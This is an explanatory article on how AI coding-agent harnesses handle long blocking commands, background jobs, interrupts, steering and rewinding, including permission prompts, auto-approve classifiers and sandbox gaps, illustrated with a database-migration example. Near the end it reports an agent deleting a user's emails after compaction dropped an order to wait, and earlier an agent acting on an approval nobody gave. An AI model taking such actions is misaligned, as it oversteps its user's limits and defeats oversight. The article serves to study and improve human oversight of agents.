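# Visible and interruptible work by AI coding agents: blocking commands, progress displays and human oversight

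## How a coding agent carries out a long task

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop to reach a goal a user has set. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known examples. A programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and tries again until it stops and reports back. Small jobs take a minute or two, but larger ones can take hours. Much of that time may go to waiting for commands such as test suites, builds that turn source code into a runnable program, and migrations that change the structure of a database.

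While a blocking command runs, the user may be unable to message the agent, or may be able to but not know whether there is a reason to. Whether software should make long work visible and interruptible by default depends partly on how people use that access. Users who can inspect the agent's work do not always do so, and they sometimes miss faults when they do. Oversight is effective only when a person identifies a real fault and gets it corrected.

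Suppose the owner of a web application asks an agent to move it to a new database library, the code the application uses to access its database. The agent edits 30 files. It then runs a 3-minute migration on a development database, a copy with no customer data, followed by a 12-minute test suite. Some tests fail for ordinary reasons, such as a query that has to be written differently for the new library. The agent fixes the code and repeats both steps. It runs them four times in total, so the commands alone take an hour.

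The agent made a mistake in the first few minutes, though. The project has two configuration files with database settings. The application reads one when it starts, and the other is left over from an older setup. The agent mistook the leftover file for the live one. The test suite also loads the leftover file, so the fourth test run passes, but the application still starts with the old settings.

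### The loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or start a program, and it is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one request to the next (*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, 2026). Everything else comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its commands, shows output and passes on the user's messages. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line, while Claude Code gives its model 43 tools. Programmers decide in the harness's code whether a key press stops a command and whether the command's output appears on the screen, so a better model does not change either.

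Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that OpenAI's engineers built for Codex. With the permission check written out as a step of its own, it runs like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working environment and the user's message.
2. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one action. A tool call for the command line contains the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.
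3. The harness checks whether the call may go ahead without the user's approval.
4. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which answers again with a message or another tool call.

The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes nearly the same loop as common to Claude Code, Codex and other mainstream harnesses, except that it also checks each round whether the prompt has grown too long.

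In the database job, an early tool call searches the project for database settings and returns the names of two files. The model requests one of them, the harness adds its text to the prompt, and from then on the model's output wrongly treats that file as the live one. The harness carries out the tool calls as requested, and their record doesn't show the error because it is an inference made between two calls.

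A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Bolin points out that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. All 30 edits and all four test runs therefore fit into a single turn. A user who waits for the agent to finish before replying gets one chance to object, after more than an hour, when Codex puts the cursor back in the message box. The user can object earlier only if the harness provides a way to do so while the loop is running. Unless the harness runs the test suite as a background command, the loop also stops during the tests, and the model receives nothing new for 12 minutes.

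The model also determines when the turn ends, by not requesting another action. In its Claude Code glossary, Anthropic recommends giving the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, because without one "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". The database job has such a check, but it passes for the wrong reason.

### Context and subagents

The context is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has read and the results of its commands. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the whole context each time. The context grows with every tool call, and long tasks reach the limit of the model's context window, which is the maximum amount of text allowed in one request.

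Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Compaction could also make the configuration mistake harder to undo. A summary written 40 minutes into the job might well keep the conclusion that a certain file holds the live settings but drop the search result that listed a second candidate.

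An agent can also delegate part of the task to a subagent, which is another instance of the agent with its own context. The subagent returns a summary to the main agent, and its tool calls stay out of the main context. Delegating saves space in that context and lets several searches run at once. But if the main agent had sent a subagent to find the database settings, the subagent might have opened both files, picked the leftover one and returned one sentence naming it. Neither the main agent nor a user who read only the main conversation would then have had any sign that there were two files to choose between.

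### Permission prompts, auto-approve and sandboxes

Before running a tool call, the harness checks whether the call needs the user's consent. If it does, the harness shows a permission prompt, and the agent waits until the user approves or refuses. How often this happens depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode allows only reading without a prompt. A user who approved each action of the database job individually would answer at least 38 prompts, one for each of the 30 edited files and one for each of the eight long commands. A mode that accepts file edits automatically would leave the eight prompts for commands. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan before it edits any source files, and a plan for this job would quite possibly name the configuration file.

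One of the 38 prompts would be for an edit to the leftover file and would include the file's name. Someone who knew the project well could catch the mistake then, but it would be easy to miss, because the prompt is for permission to change a file and the user would have to notice that it is the wrong file.

The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking permission for each action. Claude Code's version, auto mode, passes actions to a classifier, a second model that blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. By late November, auto mode had become the general default for interactive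 sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code in current versions of Claude Code.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which it took as a sign that many were approving them without reading. That figure is ambiguous, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful reader would also approve. But a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips nearly all checks, which shows that many users no longer wanted the prompts. Both figures come from Anthropic, which makes the product.

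For the database job, auto mode removes the 38 times the user would have had to look at the screen, and it adds no check designed to catch mistakes like editing the wrong configuration file in the user's own project. The classifier is meant to detect harmful actions, and such an edit counts as harmless and is easy to reverse.

A sandbox limits the files and network connections that a command can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits. OpenAI's Codex documentation distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent is able to do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. In one common combination, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go beyond it. OpenAI also lets users have a reviewer agent answer eligible requests for them. Bolin explains that the sandbox has gaps because Codex applies it to its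 own command-line tool but leaves third-party tools to enforce their own limits. The sandbox also would not help with the configuration file, which is inside the project, where the agent has to be able to write.

### Which parts the user can see

The tool calls and their results are the easiest of these parts to inspect. Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined five harnesses and found that they store session histories in different forms. Codex uses an append-only text file, for example, and OpenCode uses a small database. The harness records the tool calls and results, so this record does not depend on the model's account of events. Permission prompts are necessarily visible, and Claude Code shows the current permission mode in its status bar.

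The context is harder to inspect. Claude Code has a command that shows what is taking up space in it, but the harness also inserts text that the user never wrote, such as a note when a file the model has read changes on disk. Codex's compaction produces an encrypted item, so the user cannot check what it kept. The model's reasoning is partly visible. Claude Code can display it in grey italics, while the harness for Codex receives a readable summary and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decode.

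In the database job, the user could find a line showing that the agent opened the leftover file. The agent never opened the live file, so the user would have to notice that there was no line for it.

### How long agents now run unattended

An hour is not a long run for a coding agent in late 2026. *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had each extended how long their agents run unattended. In its announcement of auto mode, Anthropic described leaving its models to work for hours on large tasks, and cited the self-driving company Nuro, whose research agents run overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Even a user at the desk may therefore be watching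 a different agent.

Some figures that seem to give an agent's running time actually measure how long the task takes a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours. The agents' own running time may be much shorter or longer. Anthropic has measured turn length directly, but it published its figures in February, before auto mode became the default.

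An agent can work for a long time and still produce broken code. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), a software trainer, describes often meeting people online who say that their agents built complex software over hours or days with no help. Where Gorman was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, the agents had not done the work reliably. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them, usually showed a high chance that the code was broken without its owners realising. This is one practitioner's experience, and Gorman gives no count of cases, but it fits the database job fairly well, since that was also a long unattended run that passed its tests with a fault nobody had seen.

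### Where the user could have stepped in

Suppose that during the first test run, the user sees the name of the leftover file in an edit and types a correction. The agent might receive the message immediately, in 12 minutes when the tests finish, or at the end of the turn. Receiving it immediately would let the agent avoid three of the four cycles, or 45 minutes of commands, while receiving it at the end of the turn would mean redoing finished work.

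Now suppose the agent receives the user's messages immediately, but the screen shows only that tests are running. The user could stop the agent at any moment but would see no reason to. To object, they would need to know early on which file the agent is treating as live.

Access to the agent and a clear view of its work make it possible for the user to correct the mistake, but the user still has to be looking, know or suspect which file the application really reads, and get the agent to apply the correction throughout the 30 files it has already changed. Only observation of real users can show how often this access and visibility lead to a corrected mistake.

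## When a running command blocks the agent or the user

In programming, a call blocks when the program that made it cannot continue until the call returns. Users of coding agents apply the word more loosely, to almost any session that seems stuck, and their complaints describe four different conditions:

- The command holds up the agent, which can do nothing else until the command ends.
- The interface holds up the user, by refusing messages or queueing them for later.
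- The agent is waiting for the user to answer a question or approve an action.
- The command has ended, but the result has not reached the agent, which goes on waiting.

These situations can all look the same on screen, but they need different fixes. A time limit on commands frees an agent stuck behind a program that never exits, but it doesn't help an agent waiting for an answer, because no command is running.

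### The command holds up the agent

In *Agent blocks indefinitely on long-running server processes, preventing continuation of workflow*, the Codex user SHAY5555-gif reported asking version 0.53 to start a Python web server and then create a new file. The server started normally, but Codex waited for the command to end before creating the file, and a server runs until someone stops it. The screen counted up through "Working 10s", "Working 30s" and "Working 60s", and the file never appeared. The user had to kill Codex, run the server by hand in a separate terminal and ask again.

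Any program that does not exit by itself blocks the agent, including tools that watch a folder and rebuild the project when a file changes. A test suite also blocks the agent, but only until the tests finish.

### The interface holds up the user

In May 2025, a Cursor user complained in *Terminal Commands Block UI Unless Manually Backgrounded (Usability Issue)* that the whole interface froze while the agent ran a browser test suite. Moving the command to the background by hand fixed it, but the user had to do this for every long command and pointed out that newcomers might not realise why the interface had frozen.

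OpenCode had a similar problem. Its users could not keep working with the assistant while a command ran, according to a *Feature Request* for background execution like Claude Code's. The request also included a list of running jobs, a way to kill them and stored output to inspect later.

In both products, the command blocked the user as well as the agent. A harness can instead accept the user's messages while the agent waits for a command to finish, and most tools now do. The user sees each message on the screen, but the agent may not receive it for several minutes.

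### The agent waits for the user

In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the software developer Lynch (2026) describes starting a long task before bed. Two minutes later the agent stopped to ask what to name a git branch (a separate line of changes in the project's history), and it was still waiting in the morning. This is common enough that OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* page for Codex starts its advice on stuck threads by telling users to check for a pending approval.

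A harness can alert the user or go ahead without an answer. VS Code sends a desktop notification by default when the agent needs input and the window is not in focus, according to Microsoft's *Work with chat messages and responses*. Claude Code keeps questions open until the user answers them, but has a setting that closes a question after one, five or ten minutes without input. The agent then uses its own judgment and can ask again later. This setting would have prevented Lynch's overnight delay, and a wrong guess would have done little harm because a branch name is easy to change. Guessing would be risky if the question were which of two configuration files is live, because that is the mistake the agent made in the database job.

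### The command has ended, but the agent is still waiting

In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the agent sometimes treats finished commands as still running. The user could see the output and the shell prompt in the terminal, but the agent checked the command's status, received "RUNNING" with no output, and checked again. This went on for five to ten minutes at a time, several times a session, until the user cancelled, pasted in the output and told the agent to continue. The fault was intermittent, and the user found no pattern.

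Codex and OpenCode have had a version of this fault with a known cause. A harness usually reads a command's output through a pipe, a channel that stays open as long as any process can still write to it. If the command starts a second process, that process inherits the pipe and can keep it open after the command exits. A harness that waits for the pipe to close will then keep waiting. Traut (2025) fixed this in Codex after many reports of hanging, and thought it was likely a major cause of them. In OpenCode, dnouri (2025) traced the same hang to commands ending in "&", even though the "&" tells the shell to start a program without waiting for it.

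### Timeouts

The simplest remedy for a long-running command is a timeout, a limit on how long it may take. The code editor Zed added an optional one to its agent's terminal tool in *Add timeout support to terminal tool (#44895)*. When the time runs out, the harness kills the command and gives the agent any output produced so far.

This works well for a command that has hung, but the harness cannot easily tell a hung command from a slow one. A 10-minute limit would kill the database job's test suite every time, two minutes before the end. Cursor users hit such a limit in the winter of 2025–26. Artemonim reported in *Agent was interrupted after working in the console for a long time* that commands running longer than 10 minutes ended with the error "User aborted request", although the user had done nothing. Someone replying from Cursor's side said that a fix to distinguish timeouts from real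 aborts was on the way. The difference matters for what the agent does next, because a user who stops a command probably objects to it, while a timeout may only mean that the tests are slow.

### Background commands

A harness can also let the command continue without making the agent wait. This usually works as follows:

1. The harness starts the command as a separate process and sends its output to a file.
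2. It immediately returns an ID for the process, often with the path of the output file. As far as the loop is concerned, the tool call is now finished.
3. The model receives that result and can request other tool calls.
4. When the process exits, the harness records its exit code, a number that is normally 0 for success and something else for failure.
5. The agent finds out that the process has ended, either by checking or because the harness adds a notice to the prompt.

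In Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, the editor returns a terminal ID without waiting for the command to finish, and the agent can make a separate request to wait for it to exit. A user reproduced one of Cursor's output files for background commands in *Background command format and behavior is changing without notice* in January 2026. The file began with the command, its folder and its start time, and ended with the exit code and the running time.

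Checking repeatedly whether a process has ended is called polling. It can be expensive because each check takes another model call with the whole context. *Agent guidance for long-running terminal commands*, written by a Cursor user, describes the agent re-reading the terminal about every three seconds, sometimes for many minutes. At that rate, the agent would check a 12-minute test suite about 240 times.

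An agent can check on a job less often by using a tool call that waits for a limited time. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* includes one that returns when the job ends or after a time limit, 60 seconds by default, and leaves an unfinished job running. In OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex, a single wait for more output from a background terminal can last up to five minutes, so three waits would cover the test suite. The agent is blocked during each wait, though, so longer waits can delay it from reading a message from the user.

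With a notification queue, the agent doesn't have to check whether a background command has finished. The harness watches the process and puts a short notice in a queue when it exits. Before each call to the model, the harness moves any waiting notices into the prompt. If the agent has nothing left to do, the harness can start a new turn when the notice arrives. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.115* (2026) introduced this as an experimental setting on April 8. Until then, the agent had to request a background command's output to find out whether it had finished.

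The user's messages can reach the agent through the same kind of queue. While the agent is running a foreground command, nothing in the queue reaches the model until that tool call returns. Queues can also fail. Cursor fixed a bug in which the agent told users it would be notified about a background command, but the notification never arrived. Anthropic fixed one in which a user's message disappeared if the turn reached its step limit while the message was waiting.

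### What current tools do

In Claude Code, a foreground command gets two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. When the time runs out, the harness moves the command to the background instead of killing it, unless the command begins with `sleep`, which only waits. The user can also press Ctrl+B to move a command to the background sooner. A message typed while a command is running normally reaches the agent when the current tool calls finish, within the same turn. According to Anthropic's guide to keyboard shortcuts, Ctrl+Enter instead moves the running command to the background and delivers the message immediately. On November 3, Anthropic made this automatic for messages to background agents (Anthropic, 2026).

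**Codex.** In November 2025, OpenAI changed Codex so that a call to its newer command tool returns when the command exits or, by default, after 10 seconds, according to *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the code. Most commands agents run are trivial and finish well before that. If the command starts a server, the call returns while the server keeps running, so the agent no longer has to wait indefinitely. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Feature Flags and TUI Tuning*, reported in March that this tool was on by default on macOS and Linux but off on Windows, the system SHAY5555-gif was using.

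Cursor's command-line version released on August 11, 2026 lets the user press Enter to redirect a running turn and Enter again to interrupt it, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation. A week later, Tech Dev Notes recorded a fuller description, in which a follow-up message reaches the agent at the next tool call or, if the user prefers, after the turn ends. Cursor's agent also now stops waiting as soon as a running command ends. Previously, it could sit idle until the timeout.

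Microsoft's current VS Code documentation describes three options for a message sent while the agent is working. The default, called steering, delivers it after the current tool call. The user can instead queue it until the response is complete, or cancel the current request and send the message immediately. Foreground commands that time out move to the background. Since April 2026, the agent has been able to type into them after the move, for example to answer a new prompt.

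Several of these tools therefore still delay messages by default. A message delivered "after the current tool call" arrives almost immediately if the agent is reading a file, but much later if it is running a long test suite in the foreground.

### The wrong file at minute 2

Suppose the user in the database job notices the leftover configuration file two minutes into the first test run and types a correction. The test run has ten minutes left, followed by three more 15-minute cycles of migration and tests.

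| What the harness does | When the agent receives the correction | What happens to the test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the message until the turn ends | At least 55 minutes later | It finishes, and three more cycles follow |
| Holds the message until the command ends | 10 minutes later | It finishes |
| Holds the message until a 10-minute timeout moves the command to the background | 8 minutes later | It continues in the background |
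| Runs the suite in the background, or moves it there when the message arrives | At the next model call, probably within seconds | It continues in the background |
| Kills the suite and sends the message | Probably within seconds | It stops, and the remaining results are lost |

Claude Code could match several of these rows, depending on what the model and the user do. If the model requested the maximum timeout of ten minutes for the suite, the correction would arrive eight minutes later if the user pressed Enter, or right away if the user pressed Ctrl+Enter. If the model had kept the two-minute default, the harness would move the suite to the background at about the moment the user finished typing.

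The options in the last two rows get the message to the agent equally fast, so the choice depends on whether the remaining test results would be useful. Some of the tests would fail for reasons unrelated to the configuration file, and the agent needs to know about those failures either way, which is a reason to let the suite finish. But the agent would have to leave the project's files alone for ten minutes, or the results would become unreliable. If it is going to start on the correction immediately, killing the suite is simpler and wastes only two minutes of testing.

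Killing the 3-minute migration would be more dangerous. Some databases can undo an unfinished migration automatically, but others would be left with some tables migrated and others not. Microsoft warns that stopping a request in VS Code does not undo edits or commands that have already completed. VS Code's checkpoints can restore files in the project but not reverse changes to external services. The user would probably do better to wait for the migration to finish, or to send a message without stopping it.

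In every row, the agent still has to change the configuration after receiving the correction and repeat the migration and tests, which takes another 15 minutes. It also has to make the test suite load the live file. Otherwise, the tests could pass again without showing whether the application starts with the right settings.

### What background commands cost

The first problem is orphaned processes, which keep running after the agent that started them has finished or moved on. An orphaned server may occupy the network port that the next server needs, or keep serving an old version of the code, which the agent then tests by mistake. In the database job, an orphaned test run could still be writing to the development database when the agent starts the next migration.

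Harnesses clean up commands left running in the background. Claude Code stops them when the user exits. In unattended sessions, a command that starts in the background can run for 30 minutes by default, and the model can request up to two hours. Local sessions have no such limit, so a forgotten server can run for as long as the session stays open. Claude Code also stops background commands in idle sessions when the computer runs short of memory, which could surprise a user who left a long job running on purpose.

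Cleaning up depends on knowing which processes are still running. According to the Antigravity report, the tool listed commands as running for more than six hours when they had finished long before. GitHub (2026) announced in June that VS Code had clearer indicators for running commands and now removed the terminals of completed ones automatically.

Editing files while tests are running can make the results unreliable. A 12-minute test suite may not load all the code at the start, so if the agent changes a file in minute 5, some tests may run against the old version and later ones against the new. The suite can then pass or fail for a combination of files that never existed as a finished version of the project. Giving the agent a separate copy of the project to edit avoids this. In August 2026, Cursor documented such copies for subagents working in parallel. But a separate copy does not help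 if both copies use the same database.

Results can also arrive out of order. Suppose the agent starts the full suite in the background, rewrites a faulty query at minute 4 and runs the test for that query alone, which passes at minute 5. At minute 12 the agent receives notice that the full suite failed on the same query, which the suite had tested before the fix. An agent that assumes the latest message describes the current code could start changing a query that already works. The agent can use process IDs and start times to work out which result is older, but it still has to compare the start times with the times of its own edits.

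The software can also treat an automatic message as if the user had typed it. Claude Code used to do this with messages from scheduled tasks and from webhooks, which other services send when an event occurs. In auto mode, such a message could approve an action that was waiting for the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.183, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.183* (2026) dates to June 18.

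The harness adds the results of background commands to the conversation automatically, as it did with those messages. In a later release, Anthropic added an explicit statement to background task notices that no human input had occurred, so that the agent would not act on an approval that appeared in the conversation but that nobody had given. Acting on such an approval is a more serious problem than a delayed message, because the agent proceeds as though a person had checked the action.

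Moving a command to the background can hide its output from the user. In *How to view a terminal running in the background?*, Antigravity users complained that they could see a task was running but found no way to follow its output. One considered monitoring such tasks critical and was frustrated at having to search the conversation for where the agent had started one. A foreground command that prints its output would have been easier to follow, though it would have blocked the agent until it finished.

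### When a foreground command is better

Some users do not want background commands at all. Artemonim told the Cursor agent never to use them, because it did not wait for them to finish and could not access their results. Someone replying from Cursor's side asked whether Artemonim would really prefer the agent to stay completely blocked for 20 minutes. Artemonim said yes, the agent should start the command and wait for it to finish.

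Another user in the same discussion wanted the agent to wait because, with background commands, it checked at random intervals, used up tokens and sometimes killed the process for no apparent reason. This user was running four Cursor windows on four projects and could work on another project while one agent was blocked. These are two users of one product in one winter, and better notifications would address part of the complaint. But they had a good reason to want the agent to wait, since it needed the full test report before it could decide what to change.

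It is usually better to run a command in the foreground when the next step depends on its result, or when it changes something that other steps use. The migration in the database job meets both conditions, because the tests need the new database structure and nothing else should touch the database while it changes. Short commands also belong in the foreground, since a command that takes two seconds doesn't need an ID, an output file and a notice.

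Background execution is more useful when the agent has other work that does not interfere with the command. Lynch reports that several times a day, Claude Code waited minutes for the project's tests to finish before it started reading the project's history to learn how to word a description of the changes. Reading the history doesn't change the project, so Claude Code could have done it while the tests ran. Servers have to run in the background anyway for the agent to test the running application.

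Users can also combine the two. One of the Cursor users started the tests in the background, then ran a small foreground command that checked the output file every second and exited when the tests did. The agent waited without making any model calls, and the person could open the full log at any time. The command relied on the exact wording of the file's last line, so it broke when Cursor changed the format. By the user's count, the format changed three times in less than two weeks.

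Waiting for a long command can also make the agent's next request more expensive. Model providers keep a processed copy of a recent prompt, called a prompt cache, for a limited time, and requests that reuse it are cheaper. If a command outlasts the cache, the provider has to process the whole context again. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic extended to all providers a rule that moves a background subagent's command to the background after three minutes, so that the cache does not expire while the command runs.

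For the database job, the migration should run in the foreground. The test suite could start there too, if the user can move it to the background or stop it as soon as they see the wrong file name.

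## Stopping, redirecting and rewinding an agent at work

A user who spots the wrong file name in the database job can do more than stop the agent. Coding tools offer five main ways to intervene:

- Killing a process ends one command. The turn continues, and the agent receives whatever the command printed before it ended.
- Ending a turn stops the loop. The harness sends nothing more to the model until there is a new message.
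- Queueing a message changes nothing at first. The harness holds the message and delivers it at a set point, such as the end of the turn.
- Steering gives the agent new information or instructions mid-turn without ending its work.
- Rewinding returns the project, the conversation or both to a checkpoint, which is a state the tool saved earlier. Forking also starts from a checkpoint, but it continues in a copy and keeps the original.

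Suppose the user acts two minutes into the first test run, when the agent has edited the files and migrated the development database.

| Act | What keeps going | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the test process | The agent's turn | Partial test results, and perhaps test data in the database |
| Ending the turn | Possibly some background commands | All the edits so far, and a conversation the user can continue |
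| Queueing a correction | The tests and the agent's turn | A waiting message, while the agent may make more edits based on the wrong file |
| Steering | The agent's turn, and usually the tests | A context that contains both the mistake and the correction |
| Rewinding to before the first edit | Nothing, if the user ends the turn first | The original files and a database that no longer matches them |
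| Forking from the same point | The original session, if the user leaves it running | Two versions of the project |

Tools use the terms "queued" and "steering" inconsistently. Claude Code's documentation calls a message queued when it arrives after the current tool calls, while VS Code's calls this steering. A key's effect can also depend on what the agent is doing. According to Anthropic's guide to keyboard shortcuts, Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code keeps the turn going if the running command can move to the background, but ends the turn if it can't or if the model is only writing a response.

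Pressing Esc in Claude Code ends the turn, but the harness then immediately sends any messages the user has queued. A user who queued "then migrate the test database too" and later pressed Esc to halt everything would start a new turn with that request. To avoid this, they would have to press Up first, which moves queued messages back into the input box.

### Stopping a migration halfway

An instant stop is riskier during the migration than during the tests. Suppose the migration splits a column of customer names into first names and surnames. It adds two new columns, copies the names into them in batches, deletes the old column and records that it has run. The user stops it after 90 seconds, when it has copied half the names.

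The result depends on the database. PostgreSQL can run all these steps as one transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the migration uses a transaction and stops halfway, PostgreSQL discards the changes, and the user loses 90 seconds. MySQL makes each structural change permanent as soon as it completes, so the two new columns would stay, with half the names in them and no record that the migration had run. Running it again would probably fail at the first step because the columns already exist. The agent's context would show only that the command ended early, so the agent would have to inspect the database to see how far the migration got.

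A safe stopping point is a moment when no operation is half finished and the project's records match its actual state. The next one here comes 90 seconds later, after the migration exits and before the tests start. A harness can often stop at such a point without database-specific logic, by letting the current tool call finish and not starting another. Refusing a permission prompt also stops the agent safely between tool calls, but few prompts appear when auto-approve is on. The user can still type "stop when the migration finishes", but whether the agent stops then depends on the model's next output.

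The end of a tool call isn't always a safe point to stop, though. After 15 of the 30 edits, half the code uses the old database library and half uses the new one, and the application probably doesn't run. Half-finished edits matter less than a half-finished migration because the user can restore the files from version control.

On Linux and macOS, a program can clean up before exiting when it receives an ordinary termination signal, but not when it is forcibly killed. A harness that sends the ordinary signal and waits a few seconds before forcing the program to exit gives a well-written migration tool time to undo its work.

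Sometimes an instant stop is still the right choice. If an agent is deleting files one at a time, each second of delay means more lost files. Stopping the migration midway is also less serious than it might sound, because it runs on a development copy that the user could rebuild in a few minutes. On the live database, a half-finished migration could take the application down.

### What rewinding cannot undo

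Suppose the user discovers the mistake only after the fourth test run and rewinds the files to their state in minute 3. The code uses the old library again, but the database keeps its new structure. The old code looks for a column that no longer exists, so the application may fail in a way it didn't before the rewind.

A full rewind would also have to reverse the migration. Many migrations come with a reversal script, which here could recreate the old column and fill it by joining the first names and surnames. If the migration had deleted a column, the script could recreate the column but not its contents, which would have to come from a backup. A checkpoint also cannot recall a sent email or a change that colleagues have already copied from a shared repository.

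Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its public API (the service other companies' software uses to access its models) were irreversible, based on Claude's classification of nearly a million sampled calls. But a turn can contain many calls, and if irreversible ones were spread randomly, a turn with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in jobs such as emailing customers, so the chance in an ordinary coding turn should be much lower. The figure is also a poor measure of how well file checkpoints work, since the name-splitting migration is reversible but rewinding the files wouldn't reverse it.

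Rewinding the conversation has an advantage over steering because it removes the mistaken inference from the context. If an agent has spent an hour working on the leftover configuration file as though it were live, steering adds one contradicting sentence to a long history of tool calls based on that mistake. Rewinding leaves only the history from before the mistake, plus whatever the user now tells the agent.

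In the database job, however, rewinding would also discard a lot of good work. Most of the 30 edits replace old library calls with new ones, and they are correct whichever configuration file is live. The user would probably do better to steer, by naming the live file and asking the agent to fix the settings, make the tests load that file, and rerun them. If the mistake had affected most of the edits, rewinding would be less work. Forking suits a user who can't tell which case applies, because they can compare the two attempts, but each copy would need its own database.

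### Whether the agent acts on a correction

Steering works only if the agent applies the correction everywhere it matters. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with agents that operate websites. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, came out in April and contains 165 tasks on five sites, including an online shop, a map and a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab. It has three kinds of interruption:

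- In an addition, the user starts with an incomplete request and supplies a missing detail later.
- In a revision, the user starts with a mistaken request and corrects it.
- In a retraction, the user starts with an unnecessary condition and withdraws it.

The researchers built the tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 split existing ones into a first request and a later message. The two parts together had to mean the same as the original task, and the first part alone had to lead to a different answer. The researchers checked all the new tasks by hand.

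They then inserted each interruption as follows:

1. They ran the agent on the first request alone and counted its actions.
2. They replayed that run up to a set proportion of its length, normally 60%.
3. They inserted the user's message and let the agent continue from the same state.

An agent that originally took ten actions would receive the message after its sixth. A run counted as successful only if it met the user's final request.

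Opus 4.5 did best of the six models, completing about 55% of the addition tasks and 54% of the revision tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44% and 41%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38% and 37%. Three models with downloadable weights, from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, completed between 23% and 30% of the addition tasks. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption.

Zou and colleagues compared these runs with ones in which the agent never received the second message. Without it, Opus completed 13% of the addition tasks and 2% of the revision tasks, so the model was using the updates. Receiving a retraction made less difference, because agents more often reached the right answer without being told that a condition no longer applied. Interruptions rarely spoiled a run that would otherwise have succeeded. In the addition tasks, this happened between one and five times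 out of 165, depending on the model.

The comparison doesn't show how much the late arrival of information lowered the success rate. Measuring that would require knowing how often the same agent succeeds when it has the whole request from the start. Some of the 45% of addition tasks that Opus failed may have been too hard for it anyway. The tests with several interruptions have the same problem. Opus improved from 21% with one message to 42% with three, but each message supplied a necessary piece of the task, so the improvement probably reflects the extra information rather than the more frequent interruptions.

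One failure in the paper closely resembles the database job. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University on a map when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering. A coding agent could make the same error by updating the live configuration file and then rerunning a test suite that still loads the leftover one.

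I would expect this kind of error to carry over to coding better than the scores do.

 

The web tasks allow at most 30 model calls, whereas a coding turn can involve hundreds, so an outdated assumption can persist in more places. But a coding agent can search the project for every mention of the leftover file, and a good test can reveal a mention it missed. The six models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. The interruptions in InterruptBench all supply information for a task that the user still wants done, and none is an instruction to stop.

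### Stops that depend on the model

When a user presses Esc in Claude Code, the harness ends the turn regardless of the model's output. When a user types "stop" into a chat, the harness may instead treat it as an ordinary message and add it to the prompt. In that case, the agent stops only if the message arrives in time and the model answers without requesting another tool call.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had trouble with a stop of this kind. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source general assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It is not mainly a coding tool, but it also runs shell commands in a loop. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's posts about the incident. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told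 to. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

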